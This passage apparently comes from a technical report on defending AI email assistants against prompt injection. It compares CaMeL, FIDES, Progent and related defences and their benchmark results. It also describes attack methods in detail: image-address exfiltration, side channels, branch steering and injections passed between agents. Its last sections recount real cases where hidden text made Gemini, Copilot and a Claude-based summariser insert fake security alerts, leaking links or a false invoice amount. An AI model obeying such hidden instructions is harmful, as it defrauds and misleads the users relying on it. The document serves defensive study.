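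If the stranger asked for an image whose web address contains the warehouse price, the summary may now contain the code for that image. CaMeL's policies apply to tool calls, and Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL doesn't inspect the assistant's final output. The price can still leak unless the developers treat the display as a tool with its own policy or the mail program shows the summary as plain text.

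Now suppose the seller of the warehouse writes to ask for the company's published accounts, and Nora tells her assistant to reply and attach whatever document the seller wants. The program might be:

```
message = get_latest_email(sender=SELLER)
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document do they want?", message)
document = find_file(name)
reply = ask_quarantined_model("Draft a short reply", message)
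send_email(to=SELLER, body=reply, attachment=document)
```

`SELLER` stands for an address from Nora's contacts, so the recipient is trusted. But the seller has hidden a paragraph in the message that makes the quarantined model answer "warehouse budget". The program finds the budget, which contains the €4.2 million limit, and tries to attach it. If the system had only Willison's two models, it would send the file.

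In CaMeL, the policy compares the recipient with the Readers tag on each part of the email. The seller may read the reply's text because it came only from the seller's own message. Only Nora and the finance director may read the warehouse budget, so the policy denies the call and the assistant asks Nora whether she wants to send it. If the seller had asked for the published accounts, which anyone may read, the assistant would have sent the email without asking her.

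The result depends on correct tags. If someone in Nora's company had shared the budget through a link that anyone could open, and CaMeL took its list of readers from that setting, the policy would allow the theft. The result also depends on the program giving the quarantined model only the seller's message to draft the reply, because a draft written with the finance director's message in the prompt would count as confidential.

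### AgentDojo and the cost of CaMeL

Most published figures for CaMeL come from AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. *StepGuard* (2026) lists managing email, banking and booking travel among the tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack using OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67%, and neither they nor Narisetty and colleagues explain the difference. At the higher rate, the protection prevents the assistant from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do.

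CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended assistant. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than filters and changes to the prompt. The planning model has to write a program, often rewrite it after an error, and then wait while the quarantined model reads each untrusted text.

AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that nobody has yet systematically tested CaMeL and similar defences against adaptive attacks like those that broke the twelve earlier defences. This matters less for the plan than for the rest of the system, because the planning model doesn't read the attacker's email. An adaptive attacker would instead look for a missing policy, a wrong tag or an exploitable mistake by the quarantined model.

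### Side channels and other gaps

CaMeL's creators also showed that information can leak from their system through side channels, which are signals such as the number or timing of a program's actions. A policy that checks the values in each tool call can miss these signals. Tallam and Miller describe three:

- **Loops.** Suppose Nora has a confidential list of other warehouses she is considering, and her assistant's program loads a page from the seller's website once for each. No request contains a secret, but the seller can count them in the server log and learn how many alternatives she has.
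- **Errors.** If a program stops when a message lacks a price, a later request to an outside server either arrives or doesn't. Its owner learns one bit.
- **Timing.** The delay between two requests can show how long the program spent on a step that depended on private data.

Noninterference for secrets would rule out all three. The attacker can't add such a loop to the program, but the planning model may write one for an innocent reason.

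Tallam and Miller suggest that when the length of a loop depends on a secret, the interpreter should block any action that changes something, or ask the user. That wouldn't protect Nora's list if the interpreter treats loading a page as harmless reading. Their other suggestions would work better here. The interpreter could limit the number of repetitions, or combine them into one request so the seller has nothing to count. For errors, they suggest that tools return a failure as an ordinary value, so the program takes the same steps whether or not a tool fails.

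CaMeL treats the user's entire request as trusted, including any text the user has pasted into it, and it isn't designed to ensure that a summary is true.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison calls CaMeL the first mitigation he has seen that claims strong guarantees, but he is nervous about any system that makes ordinary users think about security policies, which he still finds hard after two decades of working on application security. Tallam and Miller would reduce the number of approval requests by sorting actions by risk. Reading would need only a basic check, and a change inside the user's own account would need a quick confirmation if untrusted text had influenced it. Sending email would always need full checks and the user's approval, so an assistant that drafts replies all day would still have to ask before sending each one.

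### Six patterns and what they give up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, June 2025) lists CaMeL among six ways of building a restricted assistant. Three of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL. The team doubts that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so they ask which useful agents developers can make safe by limiting what they do. All six designs follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

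The table describes each pattern and how it would work for Nora's mail.

| Pattern | How it works | Summarising | Drafting | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Unsuitable, since the model can't read the mail | Ready-made replies only | Most of the model's flexibility |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any data | Suitable | Suitable, but a stranger can alter the text | Changing the plan after reading |
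| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and returns a restricted answer | Very suitable for sorting, counting and separate summaries | Poor | Connections between messages |
| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | Suitable | Suitable, but the draft may contain anything the quarantined model read | A planner that can judge what the mail says |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Suitable | The best fit, if policies check the recipient and attachments | Simplicity and speed |
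| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Little help, since the attack is in the mail | Helps if the user pasted hostile text into the request | Answers that reflect how the user put the request |

Map-reduce takes its name from a method of splitting a large computation among many machines. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an agent that looks for invoices. One model reads each file and answers only yes or no, so the worst a hostile file can cause is being wrongly counted as an invoice.

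Nora's assistant could summarise each of her forty messages in a separate prompt, and an ordinary program could list the results. The stranger's paragraph could then spoil only the summary of the invitation. It could still make the model write an image address, but the finance director's price would not be in that prompt. Separate prompts would also protect suppliers' confidential offers, which separating internal mail from external mail would not. Nora would lose a summary that connects related messages. If a second model combined the forty summaries into one text, an injection in one message could pass through that message's summary into the second model's prompt.

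For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and the dual LLM pattern. They believe these patterns would rarely make the assistant less useful, because which actions it takes, and in what order, should hardly ever depend on what a stranger writes. But none of the three protects the wording of a draft, so Nora would still have to check each reply, including any invisible characters. They add that checking is harder on a smartwatch or by voice.

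### AgentDyn and tasks that change along the way

Other researchers doubt that assistants can plan so much in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts. In the others, the agent can follow a fixed plan, such as reading a bill saved as a file and then sending the money. A defence can score well on such tasks by keeping the agent to its first plan.

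They wrote 60 harder tasks involving shopping, the programming site GitHub and daily life, with 560 attack cases. These tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each one requires a change of plan and includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first, so an agent that ignores all third-party instructions will fail.

CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attack on it succeeded. This is weak evidence that CaMeL is secure, because a system that makes no progress on its tasks has few chances to be attacked. With no defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded. DRIFT, which Li and some of the co-authors also built, starts from a plan but can revise it. With DRIFT, GPT-4o completed 30% of the tasks, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded.

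CaMeL's score of zero probably exaggerates the problem. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each group of tasks. Li and colleagues used CaMeL's official code and instructed the agents to complete every task without asking the user to confirm anything, but CaMeL relies on the user when a policy blocks a step. *AutoDojo* classifies only 12 of the 60 requests as leaving the action itself open. A planner that prepared for surprises such as a login page might complete some of the others.

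Even so, Li and colleagues are right about errands. If Nora asks her assistant to register her for the trade fair, the form may require a code that arrives by email, and then a payment, so the assistant may have to change its plan partway through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are right about summaries and simple replies, which don't need such changes.

### Successors in 2026

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it writes a program in advance with branches for possible surprises, such as a cookie notice or a missing button. These programs averaged 40 branches and 213 lines, compared with 4 branches and 52 lines for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test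 of computer use.

If a program has branches, an attacker can influence which one it takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the model that reads the screen mistook it for a real one. The program then followed its own instructions for closing cookie notices and clicked on the advertisement. The researchers call this "branch steering". A mail assistant whose program has one branch for urgent messages and another for the rest would have the same weakness, since a stranger can make any email sound urgent.

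*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed plan. Its main agent decides each step as it goes, but sends a separate worker to read each untrusted text. The worker may return only the fields the agent asked for, in a set format, and a program discards everything else. This keeps an injection from staying in the main agent's prompt, where it could influence each later step. In four-step tasks without the defence, injections that the agent read in the first step succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% for those it read in the second. With AgentSys, 0.78% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than an undefended one. But a free-text field can still carry untrusted text to the main agent, so AgentSys can't offer CaMeL's guarantee about the plan.

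CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, keeps CaMeL's program but adds a check before it runs. CaMeL applies its policies during the run, so a long task may fail at the last step after using many tokens. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of its possible states and checks the map against rules about the whole run, for example that no path may send a message to an address the quarantined model supplied. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

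CaMeL's guarantee also turned out to hold only within a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system from three CaMeL agents. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and the third coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. An injection in the database passed through two agents as untrusted data, as it should have. Then the coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated all of those instructions as its user's request. The messaging agent's planning model read the injection and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

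Peters-Gill and colleagues had turned off CaMeL's policies, and a rule about who may read the data might have blocked that email. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the tags survive. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL agents, and 0% with the fix. Agents with the fix completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

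Weaker models have trouble with CaMeL. Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested 15 open models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts. This matters to companies that would use open models to keep their mail on their own machines. Before the agent reads any data, CapLite makes it commit to every action that will change something, rather than write a program. It allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount or whatever else determines whom or what the action affects.

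No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts on AgentDojo. The agents completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 27.2% for CaMeL, and used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL. Under CapLite's rule, Nora's assistant could write to the seller if she named the seller, but not to an address it found in an email. The rule restricts only where a message goes, so a reply to the seller could still include the price if the model had read it.

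### What products have adopted

SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reported in 2026 that no mainstream software for running agents had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design. Some of the researchers are trying to change that. At his 2025 Cambridge talk, *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?*, Shumailov was introduced as a former DeepMind researcher who now runs a company that builds tools for securing agents. He worked on CaMeL and two of its successors, so those studies come partly from someone with a product to sell.

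Google has borrowed part of the idea for its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", partly inspired by both designs. The critic is a second model that receives the user's goal and a description of each action the agent proposes, but not the web page, and it can veto the action. Google Cloud offers the same critic to businesses.

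Chrome reverses Willison's arrangement. Its planning model still reads the untrusted pages, and Parker writes that this makes it inherently vulnerable to injection. The isolated model only judges the result, and it can make mistakes. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a similar order for Gemini, in which classifiers scan emails and files before passing them to the planner.

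A mail summary would be easier to start with than a browser. Tallam and Miller suggest storing approved plans for common requests, such as summarising an inbox, instead of having a model write a new plan each time. For a button that summarises the week's mail, a programmer could write the three-line program once. The planning model's mistakes would then no longer matter, and the developers could concentrate on showing the summary without loading external content.

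## 2025 and 2026: labels and permission checks around the assistant

A program written in advance works for a button that summarises the week's mail, but not for a request whose next step depends on what an email says. Two other designs let the model read the mail and then restrict what it may do, so neither depends on recognising an injection. FIDES, from Microsoft, labels every piece of data and checks the labels before each action. Progent, from researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, keeps a list of permitted actions for the current task and blocks everything else.

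### How FIDES combines labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to everything the assistant reads. The trust label marks a text as trusted or untrusted. The secrecy label can mark it as public or secret, or list the people who may read it.

FIDES treats every word the model writes as possibly influenced by every text in the prompt. If any of those texts is untrusted, the new text is too, and only people allowed to read all of them may read it. The trust label works much like Biba's low-water mark, and the lists of readers resemble CaMeL's Readers tags.

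Before the assistant uses a tool, a small program compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- The assistant may take an action with consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the choice of that action.
- It may send data only to people who are allowed to read that data.

The rule about recipients doesn't stop an injection from choosing an action, but it limits what the attacker can gain from it.

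In the simplest design, the model reads everything directly, and the whole conversation takes on the labels of what it has read. Once Nora's assistant has read the trade-fair invitation, it can't take any consequential action for the rest of the conversation. This is safe, but the assistant completes fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, it completed 75% of AgentDojo's office tasks without the rules enforced and 37% with them enforced.

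FIDES reduces this drawback by storing a text under a name, as Willison's controller does, if reading it would make the conversation's labels more restrictive. A quarantined model without tools can then summarise the text or extract details from it. Unlike CaMeL's planner, which never reads the stored text, the FIDES planner may open it when necessary, and the added restrictions then apply. FIDES completed 59% of the same office tasks with the rules in force.

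### A reply that draws on a private file

Suppose the warehouse seller writes to ask when Nora's company could complete the purchase, and Nora tells her assistant to answer from the purchase plan. The plan is a private file with the timetable and the €4.2 million limit.

| Text | Trust label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's email | Untrusted | Nora, the seller |
| The purchase plan | Trusted | Nora, the finance director |
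| The draft reply | Untrusted | Nora |

The draft takes the untrusted label from the email, which might contain a hidden instruction to mention the limit. It takes its secrecy from both sources, because only people on both lists may read it:

{Nora, seller} ∩ {Nora, finance director} = {Nora}.

The seller isn't on that list, so the rule about recipients blocks the reply. The program compares labels without judging the draft's wording, so it would also block a reply that said only "in May". Nora can still read the draft and approve it herself.

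Whether FIDES blocks this reply depends on how the developers combine the two rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, lets data leave if the action satisfies either rule. The researchers reason that a user whose own request led to an email probably meant to share its contents.

Nora asked for a reply to the seller, and the planning model can decide to send one without opening the seller's message, so the action satisfies the trust rule. But the quarantined model reads the seller's message together with the plan when it writes the reply, and a hidden instruction could still make it include the price. Developers can close this gap by requiring the body of the email to be trusted too, or by enforcing both rules. Costa and colleagues say that enforcing both gives strong guarantees, but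 Nora would then have to approve almost every outside reply that uses internal information.

More precise labels would reduce the number of blocked replies. Costa and colleagues mention an earlier method, which several of them helped develop, that identifies which texts influenced an answer and regenerates it from those texts alone. If Nora had already told the seller about the timetable in an earlier email, the assistant might be able to write the reply without the plan, and the seller could then receive the reply.

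### What the FIDES tests measured

On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o assistant. FIDES allowed 21 when it hid untrusted text but didn't check actions, and none when it did both. But the labels in this test were unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field labelled as trusted. The result is good evidence that the check works when the labels are right, but in a real mailbox nobody has a list of the places where attackers will write.

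The extra security mechanisms reduce task completion less with stronger models. With OpenAI's o1 and the rules in force, FIDES completed 16% more tasks on average than the simplest labelled design. Many of the remaining failures were by design. For example, some banking tasks tell the assistant to follow the instructions in a file, which the trust rule is meant to prevent.

FIDES stops the assistant from copying a secret into a message to the wrong person, but an outsider may still learn something from which tools the assistant uses and in what order, so FIDES doesn't guarantee noninterference for secrets. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger rule too restrictive because once the assistant had read anything secret, it could hardly use any tool whose effects an outsider might see.

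They also treat an answer to the user as harmless, so the check runs only before tool calls. They note that developers can also check answers where this assumption is wrong. The assumption fails for any mail assistant whose display loads images from outside addresses.

### Progent's permission rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that name a tool and limit what the assistant may do with it. For one request, the rules might let Nora's assistant read mail from the last seven days and save a draft addressed to the seller. Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. When a call is blocked, the assistant receives an error message with the reason and can try another way to do the task.

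A company, a developer or a user can write fixed rules that apply to every task. A language model writes the rest from the user's request before it has seen any outside text. It can propose changes as the assistant learns more, and a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, compares the old rules with the new ones. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow, Progent applies the new rules *P*′ automatically only when

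*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any change that would allow something new needs approval.

In one Progent example, a user asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules allow it only to find that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted on Slack, so the model that writes the rules proposes allowing both actions, and the user approves. When the assistant learns the user's Slack name, Progent automatically narrows the rule to that name. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the instruction fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver identifies the change as an expansion, and the user can refuse it.

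The solver can't determine whether a new permission serves the user or the attacker. Progent receives both Alice's tasks and the attacker's order as requests for more access, so someone has to decide between them.

With GPT-4o and no defence, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and Progent cut that share to 1.0%. On ASB, another collection of agent tasks, 70.3% succeeded without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the initial rules cut the rate to 2.5% without any updates. No attack succeeded when a person with good security awareness reviewed the rules and each expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so this person would have had few questions to answer.

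Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the assistant's text and attacks that need no more access than the task itself. The second exclusion matters for the reply to the seller. Nora's task requires that email, so the rules allow it, and Progent can't detect that part of the text came from a private file. FIDES would detect this if the file were labeled correctly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a theoretical study, adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that injected text might cause a rule update to loosen them.

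Narisetty and colleagues suggest adding provenance to a checker like Progent, which developers can install without rebuilding the assistant. But such a checker has access only to each tool's inputs and outputs, so it can't determine whether the model used a stranger's email or the user's request to choose an address. FIDES avoids this problem by assuming that any untrusted text in the prompt may have influenced the choice.

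### The June 2026 test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent in June 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model run on their own hardware. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups, paired each task with every attack in its group, and ran the test three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack meant to get the model that writes Progent's rules to allow a malicious action. The attack presented the action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised.

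| Task group | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The defence stopped most attacks, and the adaptive attack did no better than the ordinary one. But the assistant completed far fewer tasks (25.8% under the adaptive attack) and needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

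The test provides little evidence about mail assistants, because no attack in the office group, which covers email and calendars, succeeded even without Progent. When a user asked about the day's appointments, the small model read an injection in one of them, ignored it and answered the question. Progent therefore had no successful attacks to prevent in this group, yet the share of completed tasks fell by half. Part of that loss may have occurred because Qwen2.5-7B also wrote the rules. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write them and found little or no loss.

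The adaptive result is weak evidence too. Narisetty and colleagues think making the order sound harmless may also have made the agent less likely to obey it. They tried one handwritten attack, not an automated search like the one Nasr and colleagues used in 2025. They also didn't try attacks that use only permitted actions. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they have an interest in a good result. They reported the drawbacks and most of these weaknesses themselves.

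### When a stranger's email has to cause an action

Suppose Nora asks her assistant to look through her new mail and add any proposed meeting to her calendar. Under FIDES's strict trust rule it can't, because a stranger's text would decide whether it adds an entry. Costa and colleagues get around this by letting the planning model learn only one bit from the mail:

1. The assistant fetches the emails and stores them where the planning model can't read them.
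2. The quarantined model answers whether they contain a request for a meeting. The software allows it to output only yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants in a fixed format.
4. The planning model passes these details to the calendar tool without reading them.

FIDES includes the type of answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no derived from untrusted mail and still reject free text. This is useful because a "yes" is too short to contain an instruction to forward Nora's mail. A stranger can still trick the quarantined model into a false "yes", but gains little, since a genuine meeting request would have had the same effect.

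Costa and colleagues also suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a short list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. The list is safe only if Nora would let a stranger choose any task on it. She might accept an unnecessary out-of-office reply, but she wouldn't want a stranger to decide which of her emails to forward.

The meeting details are also a risk, because calendar programs often email invitations to the participants. If the quarantined model read the finance director's message in the same prompt, an injection could put the warehouse price in the meeting's title and the attacker's address among the participants, and the invitation would then send the attacker the price. The calendar tool therefore needs the rule about recipients too. Processing each email separately and creating private entries that send no invitations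 would be safer still.

Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so the tests don't measure how well restricted answers work. The method also depends on knowing the right question in advance. If Nora says "do whatever Alice asks in her email", the planning model can't find out what to do from a yes-or-no question, so Nora has to vouch for the email or for each action.

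### How often to ask the user

Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals different assistants needed to complete AgentDojo's tasks when nobody was attacking them. Their baseline asks before every action with consequences, much as GitHub's Copilot Chat does in a popular code editor. Assistants with labels ask only when an action breaks a rule. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Assistant | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
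|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Simplest labelled design | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, gives the planning model the rules so that it can look for a plan that follows them. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks.

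Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. But the assistant then trusts the whole email, including any paragraph in white letters on a white background that Nora couldn't see when she vouched for it. Ten separate questions would have been tedious, but they would have shown her what the assistant was about to do.

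Asking fewer questions still helps, because people who face constant requests start approving them without thinking. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would catch every malicious action, so their results don't show how well approval works with tired people. An attacker can't suppress the question, because a program controls when it appears, but may be able to influence what it displays, for instance through a reassuring file name. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, but leave the design of the screen to future work. For example, Nora would find "This reply uses the purchase plan, which the seller may not read" much more helpful than "Send email?"

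### Wrong labels

A label check depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues report that in Microsoft's released version of FIDES, data with no label counts as trusted. This goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission. If a developer forgets to label one source, strangers can use it to trigger actions, and the assistant will seem to work normally.

Costa and colleagues take an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. If somebody has shared the email more widely, the assistant may ask the user an unnecessary question, but the mistake doesn't release anything. Wrongly trusting a document is less safe. They mention that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, and warn that such shortcuts can weaken the guarantee. Anyone who could get an email past the classifier, as Aim did with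 EchoLeak, would also get past the label check.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Labelling every source takes work, and Meta proposed a simpler rule for developers in October 2025. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

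Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. The rule's third property is broader than the trifecta's because it includes changes as well as communication, so the rule also covers an email that makes an assistant delete files without stealing them.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change which properties it has partway through a task. For example, it could search the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

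The rule is easy to apply but coarse. Adding a stranger's meeting to Nora's private calendar involves all three properties, so the rule requires supervision even where FIDES could manage with a yes-or-no answer. Developers can also misjudge the third property, because an assistant that only writes summaries can still communicate if the mail program loads the images in them. Meta accounts for this in its travel assistant example by forbidding the agent to visit web addresses it has put together itself. Meta also warns that a user may approve a request blindly, and that the rule doesn't prevent false information in an answer.

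### Restrictions in products by late 2026

Google combines fixed rules, such as Gemini's block on outside images, with a model's judgement, such as the critic in Chrome.

Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers building agents. The labels pass through tool calls automatically, and the check runs before a sensitive tool does. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* advises designers to assume that an attacker or a mistake by the model could cause anything a user's request could. The release didn't protect Microsoft 365 Copilot from the ReLeak attacks, which Cato reported that summer.

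Copilot needs approval to contact unfamiliar sites but, according to SoylentNews, has blanket permission for Microsoft's own domains, which is how SearchLeak got data out through Bing. Companies can also use Purview, Microsoft's data protection service, to keep Copilot from processing files with a certain confidentiality label. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file marked "Highly Confidential" has no such protection until an administrator writes a rule that uses the label. Bertram adds that citations, titles and files uploaded with a prompt can still leak. A title can be enough for an attacker, since SearchLeak stole login codes from email titles.

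OpenAI has gone furthest in closing off ways for data to leave, but only for users who choose Lockdown Mode. The mode was limited to organisations when Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported on it in February, and it reached personal accounts in June. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that it turns off live browsing, agent mode, the research tool, image retrieval, file downloads and network access for Canvas, ChatGPT's editor. ChatGPT can still read stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that this sends no live requests outside the company's network.

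These restrictions apply regardless of what an injection tells the model to do, and they cover several routes. They also remove many of the features people use ChatGPT for. The mode is optional (Help Net Security, *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*), and OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users.

Data could still leave through connected apps, because an app may have its own network access. Administrators can choose which apps to allow and what each may do. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) tells companies to check on whose behalf an agent is acting, because a valid login doesn't show which actions someone authorised, which was also the problem with Tymshare's compiler.

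Lockdown Mode doesn't keep injections out of the prompt. A stored copy of a web page can contain one, and the model may follow it when it writes its answer.

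## False summaries and altered drafts when no data leaves

A mail assistant that cannot send data out can still mislead its user. If an injection changes the invoice amount in a summary and the user pays that amount, the attacker gains money without stealing any information. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of false text in Gemini and Copilot since July 2025, and in October 2026 a security company reported phishing emails that tried to produce it.

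### A false security warning from Gemini

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack on Gemini for Workspace, the assistant in Gmail and Google Docs, that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI products. The attacker sent an email with harmless visible text and an instruction hidden in white text at font size zero. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini received the email's raw HTML, including the hidden instruction. Gemini followed the instruction and added a warning to the summary that the user's Gmail password was no longer safe, with a phone number to call. Anyone who called could be talked into giving away their password.

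The instruction was inside a tag that made it look like an administrator's order. Figueroa thinks the tag led Gemini to give the instruction higher priority, but reports no test without the tag. The email had no link or attachment for a filter to check. 0DIN rated the risk as moderate because a spammer could send the email to many people, but each victim had to ask for a summary and then act on it.

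Google replied that it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and that it blocks phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Blocking links doesn't stop an attack that uses a phone number, so the defence depended on the model recognising the instructions. IT Brew's *In summary* reports that Kev Breen, a researcher at the security company Immersive, still got the attack to work on 15 July, five days after 0DIN published it, though Gemini's answer now began with a notice that the email contained a hidden warning. Google said it had not yet seen criminals use the technique.

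### Copilot in Outlook and Teams

In early 2026 the security company Permiso tried a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot in three places where people summarise mail: the Summarize button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside an Outlook message, and Copilot in Teams. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* reports that the three behaved differently.

Permiso first put a blunt order at the end of a short email, and Copilot refused to summarise the email. With a longer and more ordinary email, the Summarize button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the injected text. The chat pane usually ignored or refused the order, but followed it in some email clients. Copilot in Teams was the easiest to attack. It wrote a normal summary and added the attacker's text at the end. Permiso gives no success rates, so the results show only that each behaviour occurred.

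Few users know about such differences, so someone who gets a refusal in Outlook may ask again in Teams, where the attack was more likely to work.

Permiso also made Copilot add a security alert to a summary, with a link under a harmless label. Permiso argues that people have learned to distrust such alerts in emails, but that the same alert in Copilot's panel looks like a message from Microsoft. That is plausible, though Permiso didn't test it on users. In some cases Copilot also searched for recent Teams messages and put their contents in the link, so clicking it could also have leaked data.

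Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January. Microsoft reproduced it within five days and finished its repairs on 11 March. It had traced the problem partly to how some email clients displayed text and handled links. Fixing that would make an injected link less dangerous but wouldn't ensure that the rest of a summary was accurate.

### Forcepoint's altered invoice

A false alert at the end of a summary gives the reader something odd to notice. In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint tested whether hidden text could instead replace an email's real content without leaving a trace. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an Outlook add-in built for the test. It sent an email's headers and text to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a short instruction to summarise them. The add-in had no guardrails, which Gibney calls the most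 vulnerable way to build such a system, so the result doesn't show that any commercial summariser has the same flaw.

Gibney prepared two versions of an email about an invoice. The versions looked almost identical in Outlook and had 537 visible characters each, but one also had 472 hidden characters. The hidden text presented the visible details as an outdated draft, gave different details, and included an instruction for the model not to mention the change.

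Gibney set the criteria for success in advance and ran each version ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the amount as €46,200, more than five times the real amount, and a false date of 3 September. None gave the real deadline of 21 August or mentioned that the email contradicted itself.

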